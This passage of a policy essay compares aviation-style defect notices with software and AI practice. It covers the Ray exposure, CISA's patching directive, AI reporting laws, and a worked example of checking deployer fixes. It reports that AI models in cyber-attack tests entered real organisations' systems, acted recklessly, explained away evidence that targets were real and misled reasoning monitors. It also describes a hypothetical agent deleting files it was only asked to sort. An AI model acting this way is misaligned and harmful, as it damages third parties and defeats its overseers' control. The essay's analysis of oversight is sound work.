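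In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been compromising exposed Ray systems for about seven months. Oligo argued that the "disputed" label had helped hide the problem, because some scanning tools ignored entries that carried it. Anyscale then released a tool that let users check whether outsiders could reach their systems.

Anyscale's position was defensible, since plenty of software is safe only on a restricted network. But users with exposed systems were in danger whether or not the problem was a "defect". Like Boeing's mild description of the MD-11 bearing, the label gave busy operators a reason to stop reading. Anyscale could have kept its view of the design and still asked every user in 2023 to check whether outsiders could reach their system.

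The Ray case was also easier to follow up than most, because an issuer can find and count exposed systems by scanning the internet, without a customer list. It may still need help from hosting companies to find out whom to warn.

### Four developers and one contractor

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, runs tests that AI developers use to measure how well their models can attack computer systems. The attacks were supposed to stay inside a simulation, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during these tests because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

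| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, involving an Anthropic model |
| May | Google's three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident from its own tests, and Anthropic decides to search its records |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
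| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Once someone had noticed the fault, private warnings passed quickly between the companies. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on the next working day after finding them. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case and mentioned related incidents at other developers, according to OpenAI (2026). An Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The dates it notified Meta and Google are not public.

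The long delay came before the warning. Several customers used Irregular's tests, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched its records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Boeing and UPS had likewise each relied on the other to add an inspection to the schedule.

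Google publicly confirmed its incidents 50 days after Anthropic's announcement, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had pointed out by mid-August that Irregular listed Google as a customer. Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Its model had stopped by itself in all three cases.

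Google's reason for staying silent concerns how its model behaved, but the fault was in the test environment. Irregular's other known customers probably lost little by the silence, since Irregular says it had already warned them. But companies running similar tests elsewhere had one less reason to check their own test environments. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that four separate announcements made one supplier's problem look like four developers losing control of their models.

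Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also treats the cases as one, attributing them to a single test scenario and concentrating on a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real website. However, Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of them. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

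The disagreement affects both the count and which records customers would search. A customer warned about a matching name would search the records of one scenario, while one warned that supposedly sealed tests could reach the internet would search the records of every scenario. None of the companies appears to have published the warnings, so outsiders can't tell which version the customers received.

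### What the companies checked afterwards

Anthropic published the most about its checks. It first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered an outside system. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find them, because an auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the six.

That search still missed the January incident because it left out a set of test runs with internet access, just as an audit misses aircraft that are not on its list. Anthropic found the runs in August while collecting records for METR to review. It then scanned about 481 million records and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

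Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they had no internet access. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It said the July account had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly.

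An early notice can be useful even if its explanation later proves incomplete, as long as the remedy doesn't depend on that explanation. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented these incidents under either explanation. Relying on better models would not have been enough. In simulated repeats of one incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did comparable things about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

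Anthropic also tested its new monitoring on the old incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Counting only how many tests had monitoring would not have revealed this.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. Testers should normally keep tests offline, verify this before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it while it works. Anthropic does not explain how it checks that they do so. A signed commitment is evidence that a tester received the advice and decided to follow it, but not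 that anyone checked the network settings before a particular evaluation.

The other companies have given outsiders less to examine. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation, which was unfinished when OpenAI published, and promised to review its approach to outside testing. Meta said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and monitoring had been adequate. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the tests and told the affected companies. It also notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

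Irregular says it disabled the affected test, reviewed the logs and added safeguards. Woodward complained that Irregular's account gives no dates, doesn't name the people responsible for the corrections and includes no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a fuller account of a separate incident in its own tests. It named the models, counted the events, gave the times it detected them and promised an independent review.

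### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

The nearest working equivalent of an airworthiness directive is a scheme for ordinary software run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and orders federal civilian agencies to fix them. The scheme can cover a flaw in software that runs AI, but not a model's tendency to flatter users.

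On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, to replace its earlier rules. Under the new one, four questions determine the deadline:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria at their most serious, while Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three of the four are enough. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks.

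CISA tried to make the three-day deadline manageable by applying it to few vulnerabilities. At one agency, it found that only 1 percent would need fixing that quickly, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update.

CISA can check whether agencies complied without relying on letters, because agencies must report the state of their systems automatically through a shared dashboard and keep taking part in CISA's scans. They must also identify and label every system that outsiders can reach. CISA reports each year on progress across the government. An automated scan is closer to inspecting an aircraft than to reading its logbook, but it covers only the machines it can reach.

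For the most dangerous flaws, the directive also requires agencies to look for signs of a break-in, because installing a patch doesn't normally remove an attacker who is already inside. In the bracket example, mechanics would have to inspect the frame behind the old bracket before closing the panel.

Repair times so far suggest that three days will be hard to meet. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported figures from Verizon that CISA had cited. In 2025 organisations completely fixed 26 percent of the flaws in the catalogue, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median repair took 43 days. If organisations completed the same fraction of outstanding repairs each day, a 43-day median would mean that about 5 percent were finished within three days. However, those figures don't measure agencies' compliance with the new rules, and teams may work much faster on the few flaws marked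 urgent.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, welcomed the clearer criteria but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so the 2025 figures are only a baseline.

The scheme has gaps that would matter for AI. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that the scheme doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. A developer may take months to find a reliable fix for a model's behaviour. CISA leaves weak configurations and stolen passwords inside a network to other measures, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). A catalogue of product flaws would not have listed the open connection in Irregular's tests, because it was a configuration error.

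The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but it also affects their suppliers through purchasing. CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that contractors' systems can meet the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules mandatory by the same date in December. A government could do the same with hosted AI models by buying only from developers that accept deadlines and scans.

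### Duties to report, correct and accept audits

Lawmakers have begun to require reports from AI developers, but they have gone less far on corrections.

| Law | Who it covers | Duty | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
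| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers | December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

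The European Commission can also demand that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. That makes the Commission the closest counterpart to the FAA in this group. It could confirm that a hosted model had been withdrawn by trying to use it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop new official downloads but not the use of existing copies.

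These laws probably would not have forced the companies to report the Irregular incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported an injury. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, but it is unclear whether it covers stolen passwords and database records. Both laws require developers to report to a government office, but not to tell other developers that use the same contractor.

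Independent audits still depend mainly on developers' consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results. Anthropic and other companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

For the test incidents, METR has a separate agreement that gives it access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. This access goes well beyond what METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic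 removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They were still in a similar position to the NRC staff who judged Davis-Besse's reactor from the operator's answers.

Legislators have asked questions with less success. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained of Anthropic's "unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information we requested" and asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings. Members writing on their own can't compel an answer, whereas the NRC can demand one under oath.

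### Whether to borrow from aviation

The Irregular incidents are a good argument for borrowing aviation's reporting system. One fault affected four developers, but each could see only its own part of the problem, just as each airline had seen only its own broken bearings. A body that received every report could have recognised the shared cause and asked all of Irregular's customers to search their records.

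Airlines use serial numbers to determine whether a notice applies to their aircraft, and AI could also use an equivalent. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every test leave a dated record of the environment's version, its network access and the model's safeguards. If the tester later discovered a fault, customers could ask which of their past tests it had affected. Anthropic's experience supports the idea, since its first search overlooked tests that had internet access.

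Developers of hosted models have two advantages over carmakers. They usually know who their customers are, because they bill them, and they can suspend the account of a customer that ignores a dangerous defect. Suspension is a severe penalty, though, because losing an AI service overnight may endanger a hospital more than the defect did.

The case against borrowing follow-up methods from other industries is strongest for open-weight models. Every airliner has a registration and a known operator, but nobody keeps a register of copied models, and a compulsory one would be easy to evade. CISA's approach, which makes each agency identify its own systems, offers a partial solution. A regulator could similarly require hospitals or banks to list the models they run, but this would miss private users.

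Another objection is that AI models change quickly. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had five major updates in roughly its first year, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. The FAA took nine months to turn its proposal on 737 MAX cracks into a rule. At GPT-4o's pace, a model would have changed three or four times by then, so an order about one version would be out of date before it took effect. But the permissions, network access and monitoring around a model can change much more slowly, so orders about them could stay relevant through several versions. The fault in Irregular's tests, for example, affected four Anthropic models, the first of them in January, and nobody found it until July.

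People will also dispute what counts as a defect. An inspector can check a bracket against its drawing, but no document specifies each answer a language model should give. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, but people may disagree about whether a particular reply is flattery or encouragement. Such disputes also occur in aviation, where the FAA and Australia's accident investigators never agreed on whether the R44's fuel tanks were unsafe. A regulator can avoid some disputes by specifying a test, such as whether an agent deletes a file without approval, but only for hazards that somebody can describe that precisely.

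Confidentiality is a more practical difficulty, because deployers may refuse to show a developer what they do with its model, especially if the developer could become a competitor. Irregular published its own account only after its customers had made their announcements, which respected their wishes but delayed the explanation for everyone else. An outside evaluator who promises secrecy could inspect the deployer's system and tell the developer only whether it passed. That would cost more than an emailed questionnaire, so it makes most sense for dangerous uses.

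On balance, the aviation practices most worth copying are recording which systems a notice affects, requiring operators to reply and inspecting a sample. Aviation's procedure for making a binding rule is slow, so it would suit only hazards that outlast a single model.

### An advisory to 400 deployers

Suppose a developer discovers that its hosted AI agent sometimes deletes files when a user has only asked it to sort them. It writes to all 400 deployers that use the agent to sort files, asking them to change their own software so that a person must approve every deletion, and to report when they have done so. After a month, 260 have reported making the change.

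The developer picks 60 of the 260 deployers at random. Each one demonstrates on its live system what happens when the agent tries to delete a test file. In 54 cases the agent waits for a person. In the other six it deletes the file, sometimes because the deployer had changed only a trial version.

The check suggests that 90 percent of the reports are correct, or about 234 of the 260:

| Group | Deployers | Share of 400 |
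|---|---|---|
| Reported the change, probably correctly | About 234 | 58.5% |
| Reported the change, probably wrongly | About 26 | 6.5% |
| Unknown | 140 | 35% |

The developer can support an estimate that about 59 percent of the 400 deployers correctly reported making the change. Because it checked only 60 deployers, the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 210 to 250, or 52 to 62 percent. It could also truthfully announce that 65 percent of deployers had reported the change, or that 90 percent of those checked had made it, but neither figure estimates the share of all deployers whose reports were correct.

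The 140 others may still be protected. If none of them made the change, the completion rate is about 59 percent, and if all of them did, it is about 94 percent. To narrow that range, the developer has to find out how many of the 140 made the change, because checking more of the 260 would not help.

Suppose the developer's contracts allow it to see which tools each deployer offers the agent, and its records show that 50 of the 140 have stopped using the agent, 30 have withdrawn the deletion tool and 60 still offer it. Counting the 30 that removed the hazard by withdrawing the tool, about 264 of the 350 active deployers, or 75 percent, are now protected. The developer has 60 deployers to telephone, starting with those whose agents handle the most files. It can also block the deletion tool for the 50 inactive accounts until their owners confirm the change.

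The issuer still has to deal with the roughly 26 wrong reports and has identified only six of them. It could ask the remaining 200 deployers that reported the change to run the same demonstration and send a recording. About 20 would probably find that their change had not worked.

If the same agent ran on an open-weight model, the developer could publish the same instructions but would have no list of deployers. Even if it received 260 reports and verified 60 of them, it could not calculate a completion rate, because it would not know the total number of deployers.
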